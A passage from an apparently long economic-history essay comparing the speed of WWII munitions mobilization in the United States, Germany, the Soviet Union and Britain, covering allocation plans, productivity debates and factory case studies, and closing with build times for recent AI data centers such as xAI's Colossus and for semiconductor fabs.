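Its successor, the Controlled Materials Plan, left most of those decisions to others. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) initially limits the controlled materials to carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminum. The Army, the Navy and the other claimant agencies estimated how much of each they needed. The Board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency a fixed quantity. Each agency trimmed its program to fit and divided its share among its main contractors, who passed part of theirs to subcontractors. Every order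 carried an allotment number, which the mill honored like a ration ticket. Firms that sold standard parts to many customers got their allotments directly from the Board.

Unlike priority ratings, tickets could be limited to roughly what the mills could produce. In the last quarter of 1943 the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, but the supply was 15.4 million. The Board allotted 16.7 million, and contractors ended up with tickets for 15.9 million.

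The plan became compulsory only when munitions output was near its peak, and even its partial operation began in April 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). Nathan had predicted in October 1942 that the plan would do little to help meet the 1943 goals, because metal allotted in the spring takes months to become a finished weapon. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also tested whether munitions output grew faster after the plan took effect. They found a slight increase in growth, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no increase at all.

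### How much of the shortage was real?

The ticket records suggest that agencies asked for more than they needed. In the last quarter of 1943 they requested 450 million pounds of unalloyed copper when the supply was 345 million, an apparent shortage of 105 million. Yet the tickets they issued gave contractors claims to only 331 million pounds, less than the supply. Some of the difference between requests and tickets came from agencies shrinking their programs when they got less than they asked for, rather than from padding. The office that allotted aluminum to aircraft plants also overstated its needs for a time, keeping what one account calls a "double set of books".

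These figures come from late 1943, when new plants were opening and the services were cutting some orders, so they are weak evidence about 1942. The earlier aluminum shortage seems to have been mostly real, because producers had to build plants to end it. Even so, aluminum output rose by two-thirds in 1943 while the weight of airframes more than doubled. Aircraft makers may have used metal that had accumulated in stockrooms and half-built planes, or taken a larger share of the supply.

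The building program caused part of the shortage. In 1942 the country spent $21.8 billion on new plant and other facilities, compared with $31.6 billion on munitions. Much of this construction used the same steel, copper and machine tools as weapons did. As construction tapered off, it released materials and workers. Better planning could have avoided some of the construction, especially plants that opened after the need had passed, but without new aluminum plants the country would have built far fewer bombers.

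Machine tools were the program's most clearly physical shortage, because toolmakers needed skilled workers and more tools to expand. Better allocation could get more from the existing stock, and the idle night shifts suggest that officials never got all they could from it. The shortage of steel plate was less clearly physical. The country had plenty of steel, and mills could make up part of the shortfall by rolling plate on machinery meant for thinner sheet.

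### Synthetic rubber

In early 1942 Japan captured the plantations that supplied 90 percent of America's natural rubber. The Allies had controlled them throughout the prewar years but had not stockpiled enough rubber. American companies already knew how to make synthetic rubber but had almost no plants to make it in. German chemists had developed one type from the chemicals butadiene and styrene before the war, and American plants made about 8,000 tons of all types in 1941.

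Officials and companies spent part of 1942 arguing over which process to use and whether to make butadiene from petroleum or grain alcohol. Petroleum was the obvious choice, but aviation gasoline needed the same refinery products. In September a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch called for faster progress, and Roosevelt put a railroad executive, William Jeffers, in charge. Jeffers had to compete for components with the Navy's escort ships and aviation-fuel plants. Time reports that he had to make do with 43.6 percent of what he wanted.

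Output rose tenfold in 1943 once the plants opened, which suggests that many of them took about a year to build and start up. It reached an annual rate of almost 800,000 tons by the second quarter of 1944 and then leveled off, so the industry took about two and a half years from Pearl Harbor to reach full output. If the government had begun in June 1940, when it was already ordering other war plants, and the work had taken just as long, the industry would have reached full output around December 1942. An earlier start would have needed scarce machinery in 1941, but much of the delay was organizational.

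The country got through the wait by drawing down its stockpile of natural rubber, which fell from a peak of 633,000 tons in 1942 to 140,000 at the start of 1944. By the end of that year, demand for heavy truck tires had made other ingredients scarce, including carbon black, a powder that strengthens rubber. The Board planned 26 new plants to make it. Large tires also still required some natural rubber, and only 96,000 tons were left.

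## How long did the whole mobilization take, and what did it cost?

Synthetic rubber reached full output about two and a half years after Pearl Harbor. Munitions as a whole took just under two years from the same date, but that understates the time needed because the country had been ordering arms plants since 1940.

The War Production Board valued each year's munitions at the unit costs of August 1943, so rising prices do not distort the trend.

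| Year | Munitions output, billion dollars | Share of 1944 output |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2–6 | 3–10% |
| 1941 | 8.5 | 14% |
| 1942 | 31.6 | 51% |
| 1943 | 56.4 | 92% |
| 1944 | 61.3 | 100% |

The 1940 figure is uncertain. The War Production Board's figure of $500 million a month would total $6 billion for the year. But according to British Official Wireless' *U.S. War Production*, the Board's report for August 1943 showed that munitions output had risen nearly 30-fold in three years, which implies only about $170 million a month in August 1940. The lower figure fits better with aircraft production, which nearly quadrupled by weight between 1940 and 1941.

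*The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field 2025) dates the peak of the mobilization to November 1943. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* puts it in late 1943 and early 1944, when output was about $5.3 billion a month. Output averaged $2.6 billion a month in 1942 and rose throughout the year, so it probably passed half its peak around the middle of that year.

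| Clock starts at | Time to half of peak | Time to peak |
|---|---|---|
| Large foreign aircraft orders, about mid-1938 | 4 years | 5 years 4 months |
| Fall of France, June 1940 | 2 years | 3 years 5 months |
| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | 7 months | 1 year 11 months |

The fall of France is the most sensible starting point for measuring the mobilization. The orders of 1938 were small compared with what followed, and Pearl Harbor is too late because the government's defense commission had already signed contracts worth 9 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) by October 1940, as Gordon and Krenn (2014) report in *The End of the Great Depression 1939-41*.

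In his war memoir *The Gathering Storm* (reissued by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019), Winston Churchill calls munitions production on a national scale "a four years' task" that yields nothing in the first year, very little in the second, a lot in the third and "a flood" in the fourth. Counting from June 1940, American output peaked in the fourth year, which fits this rule of thumb, but it had already reached about half of that peak by the end of the second year, far more than "very little". Churchill knew the subject from running Britain's Ministry of Munitions in the First World War, but he wrote the memoir after the Second, so the rule is not a forecast that events confirmed.

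Part of the lag came from construction, which peaked in the third quarter of 1942, more than a year before munitions did, according to figures from the federal Bureau of Economic Analysis.

### What existed before the clock started

The later we date the start of mobilization, the more the country already had in place. By Pearl Harbor, it had designs for almost everything it would mass-produce. Field (2017), in *The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential*, lists 21 types of American military aircraft with production runs above 5,000 and finds that engineers had designed all the main combat types before the attack. He counts the P-47 fighter among the few that had not yet flown, but it first flew in May 1941, so the head start was slightly larger than he says. In June 1940 the head start was smaller, because design work on the P-51 had only just begun and work on the P-47 had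 not started.

Some of the plants already existed too. Builders began work on Kaiser's Richmond shipyards in December 1940 and laid the first keel, for a British order, less than four months later. Chrysler began mass-producing tanks in March 1941, in a factory that had taken seven months to design and build. Continental Motors, a nearly defunct carmaker, had a large empty factory, which the government paid to refit to make tank engines.

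The car industry was the biggest reserve of resources for war production. In 1939 it used 18 percent of the country's steel, 80 percent of its rubber and 34 percent of its lead. Once the government stopped car production, those materials could go to weapons production, along with much of the industry's floor space and many of its engineers.

There were also 5 million unemployed people in 1941, by the Board's count, and the official unemployment rate had been 14.6 percent in 1940. In December 1939, a Pittsburgh woman was startled to see smoke rising behind her house. She had not known there was a steel mill there, because it had been idle for ten years.

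### How much slack was left by Pearl Harbor?

Economists disagree about how much of this spare capacity was left when the United States entered the war. To estimate what the economy could produce under normal peacetime conditions, Gordon and Krenn draw a steady growth path through years they consider normal, such as 1928 and 1950. By their estimate, actual output was 22 percent below this potential in early 1939, 3 percent below in the third quarter of 1941, and level with it a few weeks before Pearl Harbor.

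Gordon and Krenn's evidence from industry is more direct. Steel mills ran at 82 percent of capacity in 1940 and 97 percent in 1941, as high as in most later war years. Toolmakers were close to capacity as early as April 1940. Prices rose by 9.3 percent during 1941, and spending on durable consumer goods fell in the second half of the year because officials had ordered production cuts. Gordon and Krenn conclude that by then manufacturers were short of capacity while workers were still plentiful.

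Field stresses how little of the war effort had taken place by December 1941, when the country had done barely 5 percent of its real defense spending for 1940–1945 and built one in twelve of its wartime aircraft. He quotes two government economists who wrote during the war that rearmament had left the civilian economy "essentially undisturbed".

These claims are mostly compatible, because Gordon and Krenn describe how busy the economy was at the end of 1941, while Field describes how much of the war's total spending still lay ahead. An economy can be fully busy making cars, refrigerators and a few weapons. If both claims are right, idle factories cannot explain most of the increase in munitions after Pearl Harbor. It had to come from new plants, more workers, longer running hours, or factories converted from other products.

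They do conflict over whether rearmament had disturbed civilian life. The cuts in car production and a halt to nonessential building in October 1941 are hard to reconcile with "essentially undisturbed", though most rationing had not yet begun.

### Why productivity could fall while every product got cheaper to make

If the war had made factories much better at turning labor and machines into goods, it would be evidence that an economy can grow quickly without a matching increase in inputs. Field finds the opposite. He calculates total factor productivity (TFP) for all of manufacturing:

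*TFP growth = output growth − 0.7 × labor growth − 0.3 × capital growth*

Between 1941 and 1948, output per hour of labor barely rose, although factories had far more equipment. Field estimates that manufacturing capital grew by 6.75 percent a year, which should by itself have added about 2 percent a year to output, but total factor productivity fell by 1.4 percent a year, or about 9 percent in total. From 1929 to 1941 it had risen by about 3 percent a year.

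Productivity fell faster during the war, by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945, according to Field (2023), *The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948*. These rates are less certain because any measure of real munitions output depends on assumptions. Munitions had no market price and made up about 40 percent of manufacturing in 1944. Field therefore relies mainly on comparing 1941 with 1948, two years when factories sold mostly to civilians.

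The 1948 capital figure includes government war plants that may have been idle, but leaving out government-owned capital in both years would still give a decline of about 0.5 percent a year.

Field uses an imaginary economy that makes only heavy bombers to explain how productivity could fall while labor hours per ship and per aircraft were dropping so fast. It builds B-24s, stops to change its machine tools, and then builds B-29s, which cost much more at first. Except during the changeover, an observer would always see costs falling.

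Suppose a B-24 takes 40,000 labor hours to build at first and 15,000 by the end of its run, and factories then switch to the B-29, which starts at 100,000 and falls to 40,000. If one B-29 is worth two B-24s, the equivalent of one B-24 ends up taking 20,000 hours, a third more than before the switch. If it is worth three, the figure is about 13,300 hours, and productivity has risen slightly. The actual B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24 on average, and nobody could say how much of the difference reflected better quality, because the government was the only buyer.

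The same thing happened across the economy as firms switched from products they had made for years to unfamiliar ones. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, retells Field's peacetime example. When Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A in 1927, its output fell from about 1.55 million cars to 400,000 in a year, and then recovered. Field also blames shortages, which led firms to hoard materials and made production stop and start.

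His finding is therefore consistent with the studies that found large gains at individual plants. Those studies mostly follow a plant after it began making its wartime product, so they don't measure what the economy lost when the plant stopped making its old one.

### Gordon's case for a lasting gain

Robert Gordon, the economist who wrote about 1941 with Krenn, takes a much more favorable view. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the war was perhaps the most important cause of the great mid-century leap in US productivity. He says manufacturers learned to produce efficiently under pressure and kept that knowledge afterward, since "People do not forget." He generalizes from the Liberty shipyards to all of manufacturing.

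Field replies that people may remember how to build a B-24, but that this knowledge is of little use once demand for the plane ends. He also objects to Gordon's figures, which cover the whole economy and measure growth by decade. Unemployment was still near 15 percent in 1940, and measured productivity is low when plants are underused, so starting from 1940 exaggerates the growth that follows.

| TFP growth in the whole economy, percent a year | Depression years | War and after |
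|---|---|---|
| Gordon, 1930–40 and 1940–50 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Field, 1929–41 and 1941–48 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Field, adjusted for unemployment in 1941 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Field, also using Gordon's capital figures | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Changing the dates alone removes the wartime advantage that Gordon found. Field's stronger claim, that productivity grew much faster in the 1930s, depends on his adjustment for unemployment. That adjustment may be too large if Gordon and Krenn are right that the economy had almost no slack by late 1941. The blog Nintil reports a narrower gap from a 2019 version of Field's paper, with growth of 3 percent a year before the war and 2 percent across it.

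Even on Field's figures, economy-wide productivity rose between 1941 and 1948. He attributes this mainly to shops, wholesalers, railroads and utilities, which had to manage with little new equipment during the war and kept making the same kind of product afterward.

In 2025 a history journal published a symposium on Field's book. Its introduction, *Economics of the Second World War*, calls for similar studies of other countries and expresses doubt that the American case was unusual. One contributor, Vincent Geloso, offered supporting data from Canada. Another, Peter Meyer, noted that wartime factories hired many women, teenagers and older people with less experience. Field answered that employers prized women for electronics and small-parts assembly, and that men's experience lost much of its value when the products changed. If Meyer is right, the change in the workforce explains only part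 of the decline.

Rockoff accepts that productivity fell but suggests that winning the production battle made engineers more confident and companies more willing to pay for research. Field grants that this is hard to test and adds that overconfidence after the victory may have contributed to the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam. He notes that Gordon "remains a skeptic".

### What people gave up

The munitions program cost $183 billion, according to The Army Air Forces in World War II, and aircraft accounted for almost a quarter of it. The program also left civilians with fewer goods to buy. Purchases of durable goods, measured in 1939 prices, fell from $6 billion in 1941 to $2.3 billion in 1944. Carmakers built no passenger cars from late February 1942 until October 1945, and sent half-finished assemblies and many of their specialized tools to be melted down. The government also banned the production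 of television sets for more than three years, just as they were reaching the market.

Total consumption held up much better. The Board's figures show it 4 percent lower in 1943 than in 1941, but Rockoff uses a later series and finds it higher in every year of the war than in 1940. Price controls and rationing make both estimates doubtful. Households saved about a quarter of their income from 1942 to 1944, largely because they could not buy what they wanted.

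Many people worked longer hours. Tire plants went to a seven-day week in 1944, and that July General Somervell ordered a 54-hour week for civilians working for the Army's supply branch. Workers also changed jobs more often. In 1943, about 5% of manufacturing employees quit each month, compared with 2% in 1941.

Some people died during the mobilization, including at the Pentagon construction site and in the B-29 crash in Seattle. We can't tell from these two cases how many people died nationally, or how many of those deaths were due to haste rather than to more people working in dangerous jobs.

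Much of the new industry had no use after the war. Of Field's 21 mass-produced aircraft types, 15 were out of production by the end of 1945. Manufacturers built only 742 of the postwar B-52 bombers, compared with more than 18,000 B-24s. Munitions employment was falling before Japan surrendered, from 9.1 million in early 1945 to about 8 million in mid-July, according to the BEA. Some plants switched to other products, including an aircraft factory in the East that began making tires in 1944. But Field notes that much of the equipment was too specialized to convert.

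### More capacity, or the same capacity redirected?

In the Board's national accounts, annual war output rose by $44 billion between 1941 and 1944, from $10 billion to $54 billion in 1939 prices. Other output fell by $20 billion, from $101 billion to $81 billion. As a rough estimate, a little under half of the increase in war output replaced other production, and the rest came from growth in total output.

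Total output rose by 22 percent in three years, while munitions output rose about sevenfold. The number of people at work or in uniform rose by 25 percent, as 4 million unemployed people found jobs or joined the military and the labor force grew by 8 million. Total output grew roughly in line with that number, so there is little sign here of a faster way to expand an economy.

The country added factories and machines quickly. Spending on new facilities, including housing, roads and military bases, came to about $63 billion from 1941 to 1944, half of it federal. Field estimates that government-owned capital in manufacturing rose from 8 percent of private capital in 1941 to 50 percent in 1944. If private capital stayed the same, total manufacturing capital grew by about 39 percent in three years. At that pace it would have doubled in a little over six years, with the government paying for plants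 whether or not anyone would need them after the war.

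## Did Germany, the Soviet Union and Britain achieve the same?

When the United States mobilized, it had idle workers, a huge car industry and factories that were not being bombed. No other major producer had all three. If output rose in much the same way elsewhere, the American result probably did not depend on those advantages.

Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, compared five mobilizations by fitting a logistic curve to each country's munitions output. The curve starts slowly, steepens, and levels off near a ceiling. His estimates imply the dates and durations in the table.

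| Mobilization | Reached half of peak output | Years from 10 to 90 percent of ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Summer 1942 | 2.4 |
| Britain, First World War | 1916 | 2.8 |
| Soviet Union | Autumn 1941 | 3.3 |
| Britain, Second World War | Mid-1941 | 4.4 |

Harrison considers the differences between these four to be small, and they partly reflect when each country started. Britain began rearming well before the war, so its output rose most gradually, but it reached half its peak a year before the United States did. German output did not follow such a curve. It stagnated in 1941 and was still climbing in mid-1944, about 18 months after Soviet output had come within 5 percent of its own peak.

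### Did Albert Speer cause a German "armaments miracle"?

German armaments output more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944, by the official index, even as Allied bombing grew heavier. Many historians credited the reforms of Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in February 1942. These reforms cut the number of weapon types and design changes and made firms share their methods. His ministry also switched from contracts that paid a firm's costs plus a percentage to fixed-price contracts, which let a firm profit by cutting its costs.

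The index came from Speer's own ministry. *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) explains how it made his record look better. His statisticians used January and February 1942, when output was low, as the base and left out the growth of 1938 to 1940. They also included weapons made in occupied countries and counted repaired aircraft along with new ones.

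Budraß and colleagues instead used the annual audits of seven firms that made up about half of the aircraft industry. The audits show that much of what Speer supposedly introduced was already in place. The air ministry had switched to fixed prices in 1937. In 1938 it chose a twin-engine Junkers bomber, the Ju 88, for mass production. Junkers shared its methods with the other firms that built the plane. Speer did not take direct control of aircraft production until March 1944.

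Three of these firms needed an average of 100,000 labor hours to build a Ju 88 in October 1939, but only 15,317 in August 1941, six months before Speer took office. Across all seven firms, value added per manual worker rose by 17 percent a year in 1938 and 1939 but by less than 4 percent a year in 1942 and 1943. Before 1941 the firms' plant and equipment also grew by about 18 percent a year and their manual workforce by almost 25 percent.

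The slowdown under Speer was probably milder than these figures suggest, because they value output at prices that the air ministry kept cutting. By 1943 Junkers needed about 7,000 hours per bomber, less than half the three-firm average in 1941. This drop overstates the gain in productivity if Junkers had passed work to suppliers. But another firm, Siebel, introduced assembly lines and cut the workers it needed for final assembly of each Ju 88 from 9 to 2.2 between 1941 and 1943. Productivity was still rising under Speer, although the largest gains came before him.

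Other munitions plants may have had a worse start to the war. Harrison cites estimates that output per worker in German munitions fell by a quarter between 1939 and 1941, then more than doubled by 1944. If so, part of the later rise only restored the 1939 level. Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, revised the figures for the whole armaments industry and found continuous expansion except in 1941, with no break in 1942. Harrison also finds that growth after 1941 only returned to its earlier trend. Historians still disagree about how productive German plants were before Speer, but neither account shows him putting output on a faster long-run path.

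The Ju 88 took about three and a half years to go from selection, in May 1938, to smooth production at the end of 1941, compared with three years for Willow Run. Changing products disrupted production in Germany too. Heinkel's plant at Oranienburg switched from complete bombers to Ju 88 wings in 1940 and to a new bomber in 1942, and its productivity fell after each change.

Germany also relied on forced labor. By 1944, foreign workers and prisoners of war made up a third of its munitions workforce. At Oranienburg, concentration camp prisoners were 53 percent of the manual workers by March of that year.

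### The Type XXI submarine

Speer had much more control over submarines. By May 1943 the Allies were sinking more than one German submarine a day, and the navy wanted the Type XXI, a new model that could travel fast underwater. According to Jones (2014), *Innovation for Its Own Sake*, the navy gave Speer's ministry control of shipbuilding in return for labor and materials. Planners expected that ordinary methods would produce the first boats in late 1944 and put none in service before 1946.

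Speer appointed Otto Merker, an engineer who had built cars and fire engines, to speed up the program. Merker divided the submarine into eight sections of 70 to 130 tons. Inland steel firms would build them, and barges would carry them to three shipyards for assembly. He expected the first boat to take four months this way instead of eight.

American yards had prefabricated cargo ships, usually near where they assembled them. Merker was asking firms with little experience of precise work to build parts of a hull that had to withstand deep water. Some sections were off by as much as three centimeters, and shipyard workers had to tear them apart and rebuild them. The yards launched the first boat in April 1944, less than three weeks late, but it leaked so badly that it needed pontoons to stay afloat. They had delivered about 80 boats by the end of the year, but none were fit for action on delivery.

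*Getting ready*, a history on a website about German submarines, gives the state of the program at the end of the war.

| Type XXI boats | Number |
|---|---|
| Planned for delivery by May 1, 1945 | 381 |
| Not built because of organizational failures | 202 |
| Not built because of bombing of shipyards | 60 |
| Commissioned | 119 |
| – destroyed in trials, training or transit | 20 |
| – still in training, trials or fitting-out | 86 |
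| – almost ready for combat | 12 |
| – fully ready for combat | 1 |

Jones disagrees and considers bombing by far the biggest cause of the shortfall. He says engineers had solved the fitting problems by autumn 1944. The two causes are hard to separate, because planners had scattered the work inland partly to protect it from bombs. Crews also needed six or seven months of training, twice the usual time, and Allied mines closed their main training area in the Baltic.

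Some reported build times for the program are also misleading. According to NavWeaps, a naval reference site, a Type XXI took seven weeks to build, compared with 27 for an older submarine of similar size. Merker expected four months, so the seven weeks probably cover only the final assembly. The only fully ready boat left on its first patrol on April 30, 1945, a year after the first launch, and sank nothing before Germany surrendered.

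One naval engineer had suggested building the first Type XXI in the traditional way, to learn about the design before mass production. Merker refused because it would take four months longer. The historian Adam Tooze blames the program's failure on starting mass production without enough testing, while Jones argues that Germany had no time for anything slower. Merker's method delivered boats ahead of the original schedule. But none was ready for combat until a year after the first launch, so building a single test boat alongside the others might have added little delay and exposed some faults sooner.

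Forced laborers and prisoners built a huge concrete shelter near Bremen for assembling the program's submarines. More than 4,000 of them died, and bombing wrecked the shelter before it could be used.

### Soviet factories moved east

The Soviet Union had to move much of its arms industry while fighting off an invasion. Factory 183 at Kharkov, in Ukraine, the first maker of the T-34 tank, had struggled even in peacetime. It completed 183 of the 600 T-34s it was supposed to build in 1940, according to History of War's *T-34 Medium Tank Production*.

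In the autumn of 1941 Factory 183 moved from Kharkov to an existing railcar works in the Urals. Soviet accounts say it assembled its first tanks there in December, largely from parts brought from Kharkov. It missed its production plan for the first three months of 1942, according to Military Review's *T-34*, but was still the main producer of the tank that year. The move therefore delayed production by months rather than years. A new plant would have taken longer, because Factory 183 brought machines, drawings and experienced workers and did not have to wait for a building.

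Soviet output of tanks and self-propelled guns rose from 6,600 in 1941 to 24,700 in 1942, and munitions output was close to its peak about 18 months after the German invasion. But the government had been preparing for years. Between 1928 and 1940 the stock of buildings and equipment in engineering and metal production grew more than eightfold, and defense was due to get over 30 percent of industrial investment in 1941.

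The T-34 also became much cheaper. Tank Archives' *T-34 Prices* (2018) reproduces a table by the Russian researchers Makarov and Zheltov, in which Factory 183's price falls from 433,100 rubles in 1940 to 251,900 in 1941 and 136,600 in 1943. Officials set these prices, so they are only an indirect guide to labor hours. But the 46 percent fall in price between 1941 and 1943 is close to the 47 percent fall in labor hours per unit of output that Harrison gives for Soviet engineering and metalworking as a whole.

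New producers had to repeat much of the process. In 1942, Factory 174 charged 312,700 rubles per tank, nearly twice Factory 183's price. By 1944, it charged 175,300.

Part of the saving came from making a simpler tank. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, says manufacturers simplified 770 parts and eliminated more than 5,600 between 1941 and 1943. Some changes made the tank worse. When rubber was short, factories fitted wheels with steel rims, which increased noise and vibration. The fall in price therefore overstates how much better the factories became at building the original design.

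Official Soviet statistics also need careful interpretation. The government's index shows the tank industry's output roughly tripling between 1940 and 1944, but the number of tanks and self-propelled guns it built rose tenfold. If the index valued tanks at each year's prices, falling prices would explain much of the difference.

Harrison attributes the Soviet lead over Germany mainly to standardization. In January 1944 Germany was making 42 types of aircraft and 18 types of armored vehicle, compared with 18 and 6 in the Soviet Union, though the two countries may have counted types differently. Harrison reaches his conclusion largely by ruling out other explanations, such as better resources or better prewar planning, so it is less secure than one based on direct evidence from factories.

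As in the United States, the gains in munitions did not extend to the whole economy. Output per hour across all Soviet industry rose by only about 16 percent between 1940 and 1944, and in 1948 it was below its 1940 level, partly because of war damage. Labor was also scarcer than the size of the population suggests. More than half of all workers were on farms, which produced little more than the food the country needed. The government soon had to send back some of the farm workers it had taken for war work.

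### Britain's early start

Britain began building "shadow factories" in 1936 so that it would have extra capacity for aircraft and engines if war came. The government paid for them, and carmakers and other firms ran them.

One of the largest was at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham. Work on the site began in the summer of 1938 under the carmaker Lord Nuffield, and the factory delivered its first Spitfire fighters nearly two years later, in June 1940. Ford took about 18 months to reach the same stage at Willow Run with a much larger aircraft. Starting early gave Britain fighters when it needed them, only nine months after it entered the war, but did not make the factory quicker to set up. Some of the delay was organizational, and in May 1940 the government handed the plant to Vickers, whose subsidiary had designed the Spitfire.

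### What depended on American conditions?

German and Soviet plants also made large savings in labor when they produced one design for long enough, despite bombing, evacuation and constant changes of staff. About 40 percent of the workforce at Junkers was new each year, through turnover and expansion. Soviet industry started from much lower productivity. Before the war, its output per worker was at most about 40 percent of Germany's by one estimate, and Germany's was half of America's.

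No country avoided the lag between deciding to produce and reaching full output. The quickest increases, such as the Soviet one in 1942, relied on factories and machines that already existed.

The United States stands out because it started mobilizing late, increased production fastest and still kept total civilian consumption close to its prewar level. Its idle workers and car plants made this possible. Most of the evidence that shipyards could build large ships faster and put them straight into service also comes from the United States. Germany tried to do the same with submarines, which shortened assembly but left most of the boats unfit to fight.

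## Do large builds since 2020 follow the wartime pattern?

The fastest large build of recent years also started with an existing factory. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed its Colossus supercomputer in a Memphis, Tennessee, plant where Electrolux had made appliances until 2020. AI data centers are the closest current match for a war program, because their owners have plenty of money and want them as soon as possible. Governments have also tried to speed up chip plant construction and artillery shell production, but progress has been slower.

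### Colossus and ordinary data centers

Musk announced that Colossus's first 100,000 chips were online after 122 days (Fortune, 2024). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a timeline based on satellite images and filings, implies 131 days, from the first visible work on April 24 to September 2, 2024. Musk had turned down quotes of 18 to 24 months, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*.

Much of what Colossus needed already existed when work began. The building had walls, a roof and an industrial power connection. Epoch AI estimates that buying chips on a large scale took about half a year, so xAI had probably ordered many of them before the counted build time began.

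Electricity was the harder problem. The newsletter *The Factory That Changed Everything* reports an existing connection of 8 megawatts (MW), while 100,000 chips needed about 139 MW. In July the city's utility agreed to raise the supply to 50 MW, and xAI built its own substation in 97 days. The regional power company did not approve 150 MW until November, two months after the chips were running. Until then the grid could supply little more than a third of the power needed, and gas generators supplied the rest. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that the first mobile generators arrived four months before startup.

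The newsletter counts from December 2023, when a company called Phoenix LLC bought the building. That would make the build time about nine months, but the purchase alone does not show that anyone was preparing the site for xAI.

Other sites took longer, as Epoch AI's timelines show. The power figures cover only the computing equipment.

| Site | Already in place | Work began | First large cluster | Later size |
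|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Factory | April 2024 | 4 months, 139 MW | 278 MW after 10 months |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Building, and a former power plant site nearby | February 2025 | 8 months, 239 MW | 946 MW after 15 months |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 200 MW substation | May 2024 | 16 months, 103 MW | 824 MW after 29 months (estimate) |

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the campus's third and fourth buildings also took about 16 months each. These times show no sign of the large speedup that shipyards achieved between their first hulls and their later ones. The estimate is rough because it relies partly on the assumption that buildings that look alike from above take equally long to fit out. At another Texas campus, crews began clearing land in August 2025, and Epoch AI expects the first building to be running two years later.

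Even xAI missed its most ambitious target, which was to bring Colossus 2 to one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of total power one year after construction started. That projection was the shortest among the sites Epoch AI tracked, where the time to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that the site had only about 490 MW of computing power after 13 months.

### What are data centers waiting for?

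A developer can build a data center in 18 to 24 months in most American markets, but the average wait for a grid connection in the main markets is more than four years. Both figures come from Spencer Ogden's *Why Are Data Centers Waiting Years for a Grid Connection?*, which cites the property firm JLL for the grid wait. Fortune (2026) reports that power plants that opened in 2025 took a median of five years from requesting a connection to operating commercially, while data center companies typically ask for power within two years.

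The table applies the test to classify each wait as an organizational or physical delay. As with the wartime press maker's queue, the classification depends on whether only one buyer needs the item or all buyers do.

| Item | Reported wait | For one project | For all projects together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 4 to 7 years | Organizational | Mixed |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years | Organizational | Physical until makers expand |
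| Large transformers | 2 to 4 years | Organizational | Physical until makers expand |
| High-end memory chips | 1 to 2 years | Organizational | Physical until makers expand |
| Permits and local consent | Varies | Organizational | Organizational |

The seven-year figure comes from CSIS's *Large Load Reform*, which describes how a surge of requests has stalled projects. Part of the grid delay is procedural, and federal regulators have ordered grid operators to show that their rules allow fast connections. Equipment also adds to the delay. An industry survey in *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), found that buying a large transformer takes up to four years, twice as long as in 2021. The IEA still considers permits the main cause of delay for new transmission lines.

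Some developers avoid the grid queue by generating their own power, but they then have to wait for turbines. Turbine orders rose by 70 percent in 2025. According to the IEA, a data center powered by its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, so a 500 MW site would need 650 to 850 MW of turbines. One company can save years this way, but if many do it, they lengthen the wait for turbines for everyone. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter, reports that developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of such plants and are building only 5.6.

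Some turbines arrive without the five-year wait. Abilene's developer ordered ten small turbines in December 2024 and had 360 MW of on-site capacity by January 2026, according to Cleanview.

Manufacturers of turbines, transformers and memory are wary of adding much capacity, as toolmakers were in 1940, probably because new factories could sit idle after today's rush. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027.

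Delays from permits and local consent are organizational under the test, since removing them requires no new machine or process. But a project manager cannot remove them alone. The IEA reports that communities are pushing back against data center projects as concerns about affordability and the environment grow.

Developers can sometimes get faster approval by building elsewhere. xAI may have done this when it put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi. It had gas turbines at its first Memphis site in 2024, but the turbine permit that Epoch AI lists for that site dates from July 2025, and the Southern Environmental Law Center has appealed against it. Wartime builders had more power to override local interests, as when the Army cleared Queen City for the Pentagon's roads.

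### Chip factories

Chip plants, or fabs, give a better measure of organizational delay because companies build them in several countries with much the same equipment. *No Permits No Fabs*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, covers 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. TrendForce and Chinascope report its average times from groundbreaking to production.

| Location | Days |
|---|---|
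| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| Mainland China | 701 |
| United States | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

American fabs took an average of 675 days to build in the 1990s and 2000s, and 918 days in the 2010s. Fabs in Taiwan averaged 642 days in the 2010s. If the American and Taiwanese plants were otherwise similar, about 30 percent of the American build time in that decade was not physically necessary.

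The gap is wider when design and permitting time is included. An executive at the construction firm Exyte told Semiconductor Digest that a fab takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe before it can start making wafers, while one very large fab in Taiwan took about 20. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to slow permits and to crews not working around the clock. Both causes are organizational, but Taiwan also has more experienced builders and nearby suppliers, and a new site cannot get these quickly.

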